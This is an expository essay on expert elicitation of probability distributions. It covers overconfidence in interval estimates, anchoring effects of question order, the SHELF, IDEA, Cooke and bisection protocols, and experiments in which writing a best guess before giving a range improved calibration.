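# Question order, anchoring and overconfidence in eliciting probability distributions, and the case for and against the roulette method

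## Probability distributions from expert judgement and how overconfidence is measured

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to state in numbers what they believe about an uncertain quantity and how unsure they are. Statisticians use the answers as prior distributions, the starting beliefs that a Bayesian analysis updates with data. Decision-makers use them in models of cost or risk. The quantity can be anything with one true value that the expert does not know. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop where five specialists judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035.

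Few people can write down a whole probability distribution, so the facilitator usually asks for a few values, such as a minimum, a maximum, a middle value and perhaps two points in between. The order of the questions may matter, because a number the expert has just stated could pull the next one towards it, and a range based on a confident guess could be too narrow. Some practitioners have experts place chips in bins instead of naming values (the roulette method), but there is a dispute over whether this reduces bias or hides it.

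The width of an expert's range has practical consequences. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that expert knowledge can do harm if it makes people overconfident. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, describe a US manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales to plan the capacity of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, cite a study of nuclear power safety whose analysts assumed a distribution of failure rates at each level and used 5% and 95% limits to set its shape. If all these distributions are too narrow, the errors compound over a long analysis instead of cancelling.

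### From a few answers to a distribution

A quantile is a value that a person thinks the quantity has a stated probability of falling below. Older papers call it a "fractile". If someone's 0.10 quantile for next year's rainfall is 600 millimetres, they think there is a 10% chance that the true figure will be lower. The median is the 0.50 quantile, so they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The quartiles, at 0.25 and 0.75, divide the distribution into four equally likely parts when combined with the median. The tertiles, at one third and two thirds, divide it into three.

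A plausible range has a lower and an upper bound outside which the expert would be very surprised to find the true value, but it has no exact probability. A best estimate is the single value a person gives as their answer, which may or may not be their median.

The quantiles above all come from fixed-probability questions, in which the expert is given a probability and estimates the matching value, such as "What number has a 25% chance of being higher than the truth?" In a fixed-value question, the expert is given the value and estimates the probability, such as "How likely is it that Canada's population exceeded 25 million in 1973?" Decision analysts use both, and *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas et al., 2008) tested one against the other. In principle, asking either kind of question at enough points produces the same distribution.

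Suppose an expert gives a plausible range of 20 to 100, a median of 50, and quartiles of 42 and 60. An analyst decides to fit a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The quartiles of any normal curve lie 1.349 standard deviations apart, and this expert's lie 18 apart, so

standard deviation = (60 − 42) / 1.349 ≈ 13.3

A normal curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. Here that range is 50 plus or minus 22, or about 28 to 72.

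The expert did not give the values 28 and 72, which follow from the shape of the bell curve once its middle is fixed. An analyst who chose a different curve would get different values. The table shows the results for two common alternatives, the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom (a bell curve with heavier tails) and the log-normal (a curve for positive quantities, with a longer tail to the right). All three curves have a median of 50 and match the expert's spread between the quartiles, which for the log-normal means the spread on a logarithmic scale.

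| Curve | 90% range | Chance of a value below 20 | Chance of a value above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28 to 72 | 1.2% | 0.009% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 22 to 78 | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Log-normal | 32 to 77 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

A value above 100 has a probability of about 1 in 11,000 under the normal distribution and about 1 in 80 under the Student-t. The difference matters greatly for a decision that depends on extreme outcomes, but three answers from the middle of the distribution are not enough to choose between the curves. The log-normal happens to fit the answers best, because 42, 50 and 60 rise by nearly equal ratios. The normal is only slightly off, with quartiles of 41 and 59 instead of 42 and 60.

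In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a widely used protocol for eliciting expert judgement), the plausible range does not necessarily pin down the tails of the distribution. O'Hagan explains that its bounds are not used in the fitting, except that they may serve as hard limits for a curve that needs them. *Getting Started with SHELF*, a guide to the protocol's software, shows that the limits also determine which curves the software fits. Without limits it fits only the normal and the Student-t; a lower limit adds the log-normal and others, and two limits add the beta, which is defined on a bounded interval. The software then selects the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. In a worked example in *SHELF overview*, any of the curves would probably fit one expert's three judgements adequately.

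An expert can still object to a distribution's tail if someone tells them what probabilities it implies. In the illness workshop, the group rejected a Student-t distribution because it could not be skewed, and accepted a shifted log-normal. O'Hagan, who ran the session, pointed out that the log-normal assigned no probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts thought such a fall was unlikely enough to ignore.

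### Calibration and overconfidence

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, because a true value outside an expert's 90% range may be the one case in ten expected to fall there. Researchers therefore look at many answers together. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For ranges, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. A calibrated person's 50% ranges, which run from the lower to the upper quartile, have a hit rate of 50%. Overconfidence means that the hit rate is below the stated probability because the ranges are too narrow for what the person knows. Lichtenstein and colleagues also report a "surprise index", the share of true values outside the most extreme quantiles a person gave. For a calibrated person who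 gives quantiles at 0.01 and 0.99, it should be 2%.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings of "overconfidence", using the example of a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, as when a student believes she had the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain of a belief, whether or not the belief is flattering. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group was overprecise about how badly it had done. People can make one of these errors without the others. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate their own scores and yet think that they did worse than everyone else. Only overprecision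 concerns the width of a range, and from here on "overconfidence" means only overprecision.

Hit rates depend on the questions as well as the people. Researchers need quantities whose true values they know and their participants do not, so they have often used almanac facts such as river lengths and city populations. O'Hagan suspects that they may unconsciously pick interesting facts, which tend to be interesting because the values are unexpected. A low hit rate would then partly reflect the choice of questions. Using a large and varied set of questions gives some protection, but not if researchers favoured surprising values when choosing all of them.

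### How narrow the ranges are

Even with that allowance, the shortfall is large. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 90% ranges typically contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time.

Much of this research goes back to Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a manuscript from 1969 and was published in 1982. Their participants were mostly Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. Each gave five quantiles for quantities such as total US egg production in 1965. The ranges between the quartiles should have contained half the true values but contained about a third. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes their finding that "twice as many fell outside as inside".

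The students did worse when asked for extreme values. Alpert and Raiffa asked for these in different ways, and Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate the results. When students gave 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, 46% of the true values fell outside them, against an ideal of 2%. When they gave 0.001 and 0.999 quantiles, 40% fell outside, against an ideal of 0.2%. When they gave the minimum and maximum possible values, 47% fell outside. The students seem to have given much the same "very low" and "very high" numbers whatever probability was specified.

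Discouraged, Alpert and Raiffa gave further groups a full report of how badly they had done and an appeal: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (reprinted in Block and Harper, 1991, *Overconfidence in Estimation*). On the next ten quantities, the share of true values inside the 50% ranges rose from 33% to 43%. In the two groups that Lichtenstein and colleagues list together, the share outside the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the 2% expected with good calibration.

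For a few of the students, Alpert and Raiffa tested whether a fitted curve would give better extreme quantiles than the students' own. They fitted a beta curve to the median and quartiles and read the extreme quantiles off it, but surprises were as common as before. The quartiles were themselves too close together, which made the curve too narrow in the tails as well. This matters for the worked example above, where everything beyond 42 and 60 depends on those two answers. If the expert resembles Alpert and Raiffa's students, the true 90% range is wider than any in the table.

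The 2025 post suggests correcting for overconfidence by stretching a person's intuitive 50% range by a factor of about 1.5. On a normal curve, the middle third of the probability lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the centre and the middle half within 0.67, so this factor would correct a 50% range that catches the truth a third of the time. By the same arithmetic, a 90% range that catches the truth half the time would need stretching by about 2.4. This is a sensible rule of thumb for one's own guesses, but it is harder to apply to other people's because, as Alpert and Raiffa had already noticed, the shortfall varies a good deal between questions and between individuals. Experts who suspect that someone will stretch their ranges may also narrow them in advance.

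People are considerably less overconfident about familiar quantities. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% ranges. For things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, the hit rate without any warning was 49%, close to the ideal 50%. For things they had not seen, such as the area of Singapore, it was 29%, rising to 38% among students who had read a printed caution against overconfidence. Some weather forecasters are also well calibrated. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, 45% and 54% of the next day's high temperatures fell between the forecasters' quartiles. Unlike most experts, forecasters state probabilities daily and soon learn the outcome.

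Expertise alone does not necessarily cure overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues put the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals. Half the questions concerned the university and half the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. When the answer was a percentage, experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and novices' 41%, with no reliable difference between them. When it was a quantity, the rates were 43% and 36%. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, which offset that advantage. Another 136 students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, expected experts' ranges to contain the answer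 about 75% of the time.

So the hit rate alone doesn't show how useful a range is. A buyer would learn more from a house valuation of $480,000 to $520,000 than from one of $200,000 to $800,000, even if the narrow range missed slightly. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a scheme that rewarded only calibration would be easy to cheat. A participant could score exactly 90% by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and a tenth that is certainly wrong. Comparisons between elicitation methods need to measure width or error as well as the hit rate, because otherwise a method could score better just by getting people to give wider ranges.

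### Anchoring

One explanation for these narrow ranges has influenced the order of questions more than any other. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people often estimate by starting from an initial number and adjusting it, usually by too little. The resulting pull of a number already seen or stated on a later numerical judgement is called anchoring.

In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Payment for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

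Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to ranges. They argued that people asked for a 0.90 quantile for the Dow-Jones average naturally start from a best estimate and adjust upward. People adjust too little, both upward and down to the 0.10 quantile, so the range is too narrow. To support this, they had one group give either the 0.10 or the 0.90 quantile for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median answers and stated the odds that each one exceeded the true value. Without bias, the second group's odds would have been 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Events to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, while those to which the second group gave 34% on average happened 26% of the time. Asking for a value at a fixed probability therefore produced overconfidence, while asking for the odds on a fixed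 value produced underconfidence.

This is good evidence that the form of a question changes the answer. It is weaker evidence about order, since neither group had to state a best estimate first; Tversky and Kahneman supposed that people had an anchor in mind. Block and Harper raise a similar objection to the wheel experiment, which shows that a number from outside moves a single estimate but does not test whether people anchor when nobody supplies a number, or whether anchoring narrows a range. An anchor might just as well move both ends of the range in the same direction and leave its width unchanged.

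O'Hagan's own classroom experiment comes closer to a real elicitation. He asked participants in his courses, about 90 for each version, for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim according to the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million were. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Only the order differed between the groups, so the number in the first question affected answers to the second. But O'Hagan supplied the numbers, whereas in most elicitations they come from the expert's own earlier answers, which take thought to produce. The case for any particular order depends on whether those answers affect later ones in the same way as a number from a wheel.

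## The order that protocols prescribe and the reasons given for it

Most widely used protocols ask for the ends of the range before the middle, mainly to avoid anchoring. Their developers had little direct evidence, so they relied on judgement, informed by their own experience and by psychology experiments that often used students. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan concedes that nobody can say which of the leading protocols is the most accurate. A proper test would have to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and ask them about many quantities whose true values later became known, but people in the field have thought this impractical.

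### SHELF

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield as a package of documents, templates and software for eliciting distributions from a group, though a facilitator can also use it with one expert. Before any discussion, each expert works through these steps and writes the answers down privately:

1. The expert gives a plausible range, with a lower bound L and an upper bound U.
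2. The facilitator challenges the bounds. The expert imagines hearing that someone has found the true value and that it lies just outside the range. If the expert would assume that the report was wrong, the bound stands. If the value seems possible after all, the expert moves the bound outwards.
3. The facilitator finds the lowest L and the highest U in the group, points out that all further judgements can stay between them, and asks again whether anyone's range is too narrow.
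4. The expert gives a median, M.
5. The expert gives the quartiles, by finding the value that splits the range below M into two equally likely parts and the value that does the same above M.

In the tertile version, the expert gives tertiles instead of quartiles in the last step. A third version uses roulette, although the SHELF guidance recommends the other two.

O'Hagan gives two reasons for starting with the range. It makes experts think about everything that could happen before they settle on a central value, which should counter overconfidence. It also means that each expert starts from their own numbers, rather than from a facilitator's suggestions, which might act as anchors. Step 3 weakens the second reason, because the facilitator announces the group's lowest and highest bounds just before the experts judge the median, so most of them hear at least one number from a colleague.

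The range has no stated probability because O'Hagan doubts that people can tell a 95% range from a 99% one. He tested this on a training course by asking participants to imagine driving a taxi customer to Heathrow Airport, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. They gave a time that they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and a time that they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Some gave the 95% time first and others gave the "almost sure" time first. The first answer averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. Participants then went up from their first answer if the second question asked for the "almost sure" time, and down if it asked for the 95% time.

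The sample was small, but the result fits Alpert and Raiffa's finding that students gave much the same extreme values whatever probability they were aiming at. Question order also had an effect, as the 95% bound was lower when it was asked second. SHELF avoids relying on such bounds by taking the expert's uncertainty from the quartiles or tertiles. The European Food Safety Authority specifies the same judgements (plausible range, median and quartiles) for its version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds.

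### The four-step method

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a sequence that also starts with the ends but finishes differently. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. They wrote the guide mainly for conservation scientists, who often have to consult experts by email on a small budget. For each quantity, the expert gives:

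1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. a percentage for how confident they are that the range contains the truth.

Experts therefore choose their own range and then assign it a probability, so the last step is a fixed-value question. In SHELF, experts give the median and quartiles by answering fixed-probability questions.

Hemming and colleagues, citing a 1990 textbook by Morgan and Henrion, say that asking for the lowest and highest values first encourages experts to consider evidence for relatively extreme outcomes and keeps them from anchoring on a best estimate. The words "plausible" and "realistic" discourage experts from giving limits so wide that they are useless, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. The SHELF challenge, by contrast, can only push the bounds outwards.

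Experts usually have to choose a confidence level between 50% and 100%. Anyone who is less than 50% confident in a range thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside it, and in the experience of Hemming and colleagues, experts rarely believe that. When the quantity is the probability of a single event, the facilitator drops the fourth question, which would ask experts how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

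One expert may be 60% confident in a range and another 90%, so the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level before the group compares them:

lower end = B − (B − L) × S / C

upper end = B + (U − B) × S / C

L, B and U are the expert's lowest value, best guess and highest value. C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the common level, typically 80% or 90%. Suppose an expert gives 40, 50 and 70 with 60% confidence, and the common level is 80%. The distance from the best guess to each end grows by a factor of 80/60, or 1.33, so the new range runs from 36.7 to 76.7. If the new range passes a natural limit, such as 0% or 100%, the analyst cuts it off there.

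The formula treats the width of a range as proportional to its probability, but on most curves the width grows faster than the probability because the tails are thin. The table shows the effect if the expert's beliefs follow a normal curve centred on the best guess and the common level is 80%.

| Stated confidence | Factor in the formula | Correct factor for a normal curve | Probability actually inside the rescaled range |
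|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.90 | 72% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 1.52 | 74% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.24 | 76% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 86% |

So the formula makes modest experts look somewhat more certain than they are and confident ones somewhat less. Hemming and colleagues accept the approximation because the rescaled ranges mainly serve to start a discussion. In their experience, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion, and experts can correct a rescaled range that misrepresents them in the second round. I worry more about the stated confidence, because the formula doesn't correct for overconfidence. If an expert claims 80% confidence for ranges that contain the true value only half the time, the scaling factor is exactly 1 and the ranges don't change.

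The method also doesn't define the best guess, so experts may be thinking of a mean, a median or a most likely value. This does no harm if the group only wants an estimate with bounds, which is what the method was for. An analyst who then fits a distribution has to assume one of these meanings, and Hemming and colleagues advise telling the experts about any such assumption.

Protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence. A SHELF workshop opens with a dossier of relevant data, so that experts do not rely only on what comes easily to mind. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding background information back until after the first round, because experts may anchor on the figures in it, even irrelevant ones. Each approach guards against one known bias and accepts some risk of the other.

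### Cooke's protocol and bisection

In the Cooke protocol, experts answer questions about the quantities of interest and also about "seed" quantities, whose true values the facilitator knows. O'Hagan says experts are usually asked for a median and a 95% range, while *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* lists the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which give a median and a 90% range. Neither account specifies which value comes first. Order may matter less here because the analyst also counters overconfidence by giving more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. This can reduce the influence of an expert whose ranges are too narrow, but it doesn't widen those ranges. O'Hagan thinks a 95% range is an unwise choice, for the reason the taxi exercise illustrates.

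Bisection builds a distribution by repeatedly dividing it into equally likely parts, starting at the median. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes a version that begins with a feasible range, as SHELF does. In its example, the quantity is a proportion with a range of 0 to 100%, and the expert gives a median of 30%, then a lower quartile of 20% and an upper quartile of 35%. To find the lower quartile, the facilitator can ask the expert to suppose that the truth is below 30% and to place a divider so that they would be equally happy betting £10 on either side. The facilitator then checks whether the expert considers the four intervals equally likely, fits a curve, and asks why the truth is unlikely to lie below the curve's 5th percentile or above its 95th.

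The Dstl version could cause errors because the facilitator asks for the "most likely" proportion, to avoid confusing the expert, but records the answer as the median. The two are the same for a symmetric distribution but can be far apart for a skewed one. For example, if an expert's beliefs follow a log-normal curve with a median of 20 and quartiles of about 12 and 34, the most likely value is about 11. The facilitator would record 11 as the median, even though the expert believes there is more than a 75% chance that the true value is higher.

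The exchangeability method in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann, 2024) turns bisection into a series of choices. Suppose someone forecasting inflation gives a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 20%. A program splits this range at 10%, and the person chooses the half more likely to contain the true figure. They choose the upper half, so their median must be above 10%, and the next choice is between 0–15% and 15–20%. They choose the lower interval, and two more choices, with splits at 12.5% and 11.25%, place the median between those two values. That gap is smaller than the required precision of 1.5 percentage points, so the program records the midpoint, 11.875%. The same procedure on each side of the median gives quartiles of about 6.7% and 12.4%.

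Respondents can do this without understanding the word "quartile", which is an advantage in a survey of the public. Kieren and colleagues also argue that the method has no outside anchor because each respondent supplies the starting range, but this is only partly true. The respondent never proposed 10% or 15%, and someone who had given a maximum of 40% would have faced a split at 20% first. In their UK and US surveys, respondents also made a point prediction before giving a minimum and maximum. The forecasts from the choices correlated with those predictions at 0.73 in the UK and 0.75 in the US. Kieren and colleagues count this as a sign of quality, but anchoring on the point prediction would also produce a high correlation.

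In a chain of choices, an early mistake can also distort later answers. A respondent who accidentally picks the lower half at the first split can no longer give a median above 10%, and both quartiles depend on the median. Choices become harder as the split approaches the true median, so some later ones will be close to random, though a wrong choice by then has little effect. Kieren and colleagues suggest adding a "cannot say" option and eliciting the median more precisely than the quartiles.

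### The anchoring argument

Asking for the ends first makes sense as a defence against anchoring if Tversky and Kahneman were right that people start from a central value, even when nobody has asked for one, and adjust too little from it. Block and Harper quote an imagined example from a 1974 paper by Slovic, Kunreuther and White, in which someone must give a 98% range for the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. The person reasons that there were about 180 million people and one car for every three, which makes 60 million cars. If a car lasts ten years, Americans buy 6 million a year, or perhaps 9 million since the number is growing. Foreign cars have about 10% of the market, so imports were about 900,000. The person then adds and subtracts "a few hundred thousand" and gives a range of 600,000 to 1,200,000.

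The width of that range is almost unrelated to the uncertainty in the calculation. If the foreign share could have been anything from 5% to 15%, that step alone would widen the range to between 450,000 and 1,350,000, even before accounting for uncertainty about how long cars last.

To see how much insufficient adjustment would matter, suppose a person's knowledge justifies a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A correct 80% range extends 12.8 either side of the centre. Someone who starts at the centre and goes only 60% of that distance gives a range of plus or minus 7.7, which contains the truth about 56% of the time. The result was similar in the first half of Tversky and Kahneman's two-part demonstration, where people gave 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles. Block and Harper calculate from the published figures that the resulting 80% ranges would have contained the truth 52% of the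 time, which on a normal curve corresponds to adjusting about 55% of the way.

Tversky and Kahneman had also expected the underconfidence in the second half, where people gave odds instead. People who are asked for a probability don't need to start from a best estimate of the quantity, and may start from even odds or from the value in the question. If they then adjust too little, their probabilities stay too close to 50%. Block and Harper also convert this result into a range, which should have contained the truth 32% of the time but would have contained it 48% of the time.

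Anchoring can therefore produce underconfidence as easily as overconfidence, depending on where people start. That makes the account harder to refute, because a supporter can explain either result by choosing a suitable starting point afterwards. But the demonstration tested a prediction made in advance, and it is the best evidence in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that the starting point affects the ranges people give.

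The same article has evidence that people can anchor on numbers they have produced themselves, not only on numbers given to them, as with the wheel of fortune. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by much too little. However, an expert in an elicitation has far longer than five seconds and can go back and check.

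This supports asking for the ends first only if doing so stops people from starting at a central value. But the person estimating car imports worked out a best estimate without being asked for one. If everyone does that, asking for the ends first changes only what they write down first. Block and Harper conclude that, on a strict reading of the anchoring account, people who have to state a best estimate first should be no more overconfident than people who do not. On a looser reading, stating the estimate makes it more salient, so overconfidence should increase somewhat. Later experiments tested this directly by having some people give a best guess before the range.

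If asking for the ends first did keep people from starting in the middle, the effect could be large. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 100, and a person's beliefs about it are centred on 50 with the same standard deviation of 10. The correct 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles are then 37.2 and 62.8. Someone who started at 0 and went 60% of the way to the lower quantile would stop at 22.3, and someone who started at 100 and went 60% of the way to the upper one would stop at 77.7. The range between those two answers would contain the truth more than 99% of the time, compared with 56% for the range given by someone who started at 50 and went 60% of the way to each quantile. Real effects are likely to be much smaller, because few people would start from the ends of the scale for a quantity they knew something about.

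### Whether anchors at both ends cancel

An expert who has just stated two bounds has two new anchors. O'Hagan argues that their effects on the median should roughly cancel, because one pulls it down and the other pulls it up. This works if the bounds lie at similar distances from the median. Suppose the bounds are 0 and 40, the true median is 20, and each bound pulls the stated median towards itself by a tenth of its distance from the true median. The two pulls of 2 cancel, so the expert still says 20.

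If the bounds are 0 and 100 and the median is still 20, the lower bound again pulls the expert's answer down by 2, but the upper bound pulls it up by 8, so the expert says 26. If the expert's beliefs follow the log-normal curve described above, with quartiles of about 12 and 34, those beliefs imply a 63% chance that the true value is below this stated median. The bounds are reasonable for such an expert, who would give a value above 100 a probability of only 2%.

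The size of this error depends on the assumption that a more distant anchor shifts an estimate more. If every anchor shifted it by the same amount, the two effects would cancel even when the bounds were lopsided. The wheel-of-fortune experiment cannot settle whether the assumption is true, because it compared only two starting numbers. But skewed beliefs are common in practice, especially about costs, rates and other quantities that cannot fall below zero. The group in O'Hagan's illness workshop rejected one curve because it could not be skewed. A facilitator has reason to challenge an expert's median that is much nearer to one bound than to the other.

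O'Hagan also expects the earlier answers to have a minimal effect on the quartiles. Under the same simple model, the effect would be larger. The correct lower quartile for the normal curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10 is 43.3. With a plausible range of 24 to 76, which holds 99% of the probability, the nearest anchors are the lower bound, 19.3 away, and the median, 6.7 away. If each pulls the expert's answer towards it by a tenth of the distance, the expert gives 42.0 for the lower quartile and, by symmetry, 58.0 for the upper one. The range between them would then hold about 58% of the probability instead of 50%, making the expert slightly underconfident. This could offset some of the usual overconfidence.

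That benefit depends on the plausible range being wide. If the expert had given a range of 36.5 to 63.5, each quartile would lie halfway between its two anchors and the pulls would cancel. A narrower range would pull the quartiles inwards. Challenging the bounds in step 2 of SHELF may therefore matter more than eliciting them first. In Alpert and Raiffa's study, the true value fell outside the students' minimum and maximum values almost half the time.

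### Other explanations of narrow ranges

People might give narrow ranges without anchoring on anything. One possibility is that they base the range on a small sample of evidence. Someone asked for the length of an unfamiliar river may recall a few rivers that seem similar and take the shortest and longest as the ends of the range. Suppose they recall *n* cases, and the true value comes from the same distribution as those cases. The true value is then equally likely to take any of *n* + 1 places in the ranking, from below the shortest to above the longest, and *n* − 1 of those places are inside the range:

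hit rate = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

A range from the lowest to the highest of four remembered cases would contain the true value 60% of the time, and it takes 19 cases to reach 90%. Few people can recall 19 comparable cases, so a person who honestly reported the spread of the cases they remembered would still look overconfident.

On this account, a question helps if it makes the person search for more evidence. Asking separately for a low and a high value may bring different cases to mind, which is the first reason Hemming and colleagues give for their order. But this is a reason to ask separate questions in any order. Asking for a best estimate first could widen the range if it prompted an extra search, but it would narrow the range if the person then looked only for evidence that agreed with the estimate.

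People may also be used to giving narrow ranges because listeners find them more informative. If they carry this habit into an elicitation, their ranges will be too narrow for the stated probability. According to O'Hagan, experts may also narrow their ranges to demonstrate their expertise, or widen them if they fear the consequences of being wrong.

Question order should make little difference to people's wish to be informative, unless stating a best estimate first satisfies that wish and leaves them free to give a wider range. The anchoring argument predicts the opposite, that stating a best estimate first leads to a narrower range. Tversky and Kahneman note that overconfidence persists even under scoring rules that reward good calibration, which counts against the idea that people deliberately choose to be informative. An ingrained habit of being informative could survive such incentives.

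Random error can also lower the hit rate, even if people's ranges are the right width on average, as the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman illustrated with a question about Charles Darwin. This happens because a normal curve is higher near the centre, so making a range too narrow loses more probability than making it too wide by the same amount gains. With a standard deviation of 10, the correct 80% range extends 12.8 either side of the mean. A range that is 3.2 too narrow on each side holds 66% of the probability, and one that is 3.2 too wide on each side holds 89%. Someone who made these two errors equally often would have a hit rate of just under 78%.

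A shortfall of two points is small compared with the 28 points in Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration. Even if people made every range either half as wide or one and a half times as wide as it should be, their hit rate would be 71%. Random error in the width probably contributes something to measured overconfidence, but the error would have to be enormous to explain all of the overconfidence. Random error is also no reason to prefer one order of questions, unless people set their widths more erratically in one order than in another.

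## Experiments that ask for a best guess before the range

Block and Harper tested the anchoring argument and found that people who wrote down a best guess before giving a range were less overconfident than people who gave only a range. If the argument were right, the first group's ranges should have been at least as narrow as the second group's.

### The experiments

Block and Harper's first experiment, the one with bicycle spokes and the area of Singapore, showed that students were overconfident about unfamiliar quantities. The other five varied what participants had in front of them, or in mind, when they gave their ranges. There were four conditions:

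- No guess: participants gave a low value and a high value and nothing else.
- Own guess, written down: participants wrote a best guess for each quantity, then the range.
- Own guess, kept in mind: the instructions told participants to start by guessing the answer and to remember that guess while adjusting it to get the low and high values, but not to write it down.
- Another person's guess: the answer sheet showed the best guesses of someone in the written-guess condition, and participants knew where the numbers came from.

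In Experiments 2 to 4, a total of 242 people gave 50% ranges, and another 270 gave 90% ranges in Experiments 5 and 6. Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, with 19 to 40 people in each group. The table gives the results for unfamiliar quantities, with one figure for each experiment that included the condition. Width is the upper end of the range divided by the lower end. The table leaves out some participants in Experiment 6 who had an extra task.

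| Condition | Hit rate, 50% ranges | Width, 50% ranges | Hit rate, 90% ranges | Width, 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guess | 35%, 35% | 3.3, 4.0 | 35%, 35% | 3.9, 3.5 |
| Own guess, written down | 46%, 42%, 47% | 3.9, 4.2, 4.3 | 44%, 45% | 5.6, 4.2 |
| Own guess, kept in mind | not tested | not tested | 35% | 3.7 |
| Another person's guess | 27%, 33% | 2.6, 2.8 | 31% | 3.3 |

Four experiments included both a no-guess group and a written-guess group, and in each the written guess raised the hit rate by 9 to 12 points. Because the groups were small, each difference could be off by 8 to 11 points either way, so the agreement between experiments is more convincing than any single result. The printed warning in the first experiment produced a gain of about the same size. In a preliminary test, telling people about overconfidence without warning them against it made no difference.

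The 90% ranges improved because they were wider. For the 50% ranges, neither the width nor the accuracy of the estimates changed reliably, and Block and Harper think slight improvements in both together produced more hits.

Participants who wrote a guess set the ends of the range by multiplying and dividing it by about the same factor, whereas the imagined estimator of car imports added and subtracted a few hundred thousand. Someone whose guess was 100 typically gave a 50% range of about 48 to 200. For the same guess, people asked for a 90% range typically gave about 45 to 210. The two groups were different people answering partly different questions, but the stated probability seems to have hardly affected the width, as Alpert and Raiffa had found with extreme quantiles.

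A written guess therefore helps much more with 50% ranges than with 90% ranges. It cut the shortfall in the hit rate from 15 points to about 5 at the 50% level, but only from 55 points to about 46 at the 90% level. Block and Harper recommend combining it with other techniques when a decision needs a high level of confidence. A written guess is one of the easiest psychological manipulations to use. In a reply to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, Jon Baron writes that no mathematical correction for overconfidence will work consistently, but that some psychological manipulations might help a lot.

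### Anchoring without the predicted overconfidence

Participants who saw another person's guess moved towards it. Block and Harper took the middle of each range as the participant's implied estimate and compared it with the guess on the sheet. The correlation was about 0.4 in the experiments with 50% ranges and 0.53 in Experiment 6. When they randomly paired guesses with participants who had not seen them, the correlation was close to zero.

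Yet these participants were not reliably more overconfident than people who saw no guess. Pooling the comparisons in Experiments 4 and 6 gives a hit rate about 2 points lower with a supplied guess, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so a small harmful effect is still possible. The 27% hit rate in Experiment 3 is the lowest in the table, but that experiment had no comparison group without a guess.

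The supplied guesses may have done no harm partly because another person's guess, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, is evidence. A sensible person would take some account of it, and might narrow the range if the other person seemed well informed. The guesses also came from people much like those who received them, so moving towards them did not make the estimates noticeably less accurate. A badly wrong number from a facilitator could do more damage by shifting the whole range away from the truth without changing its width.

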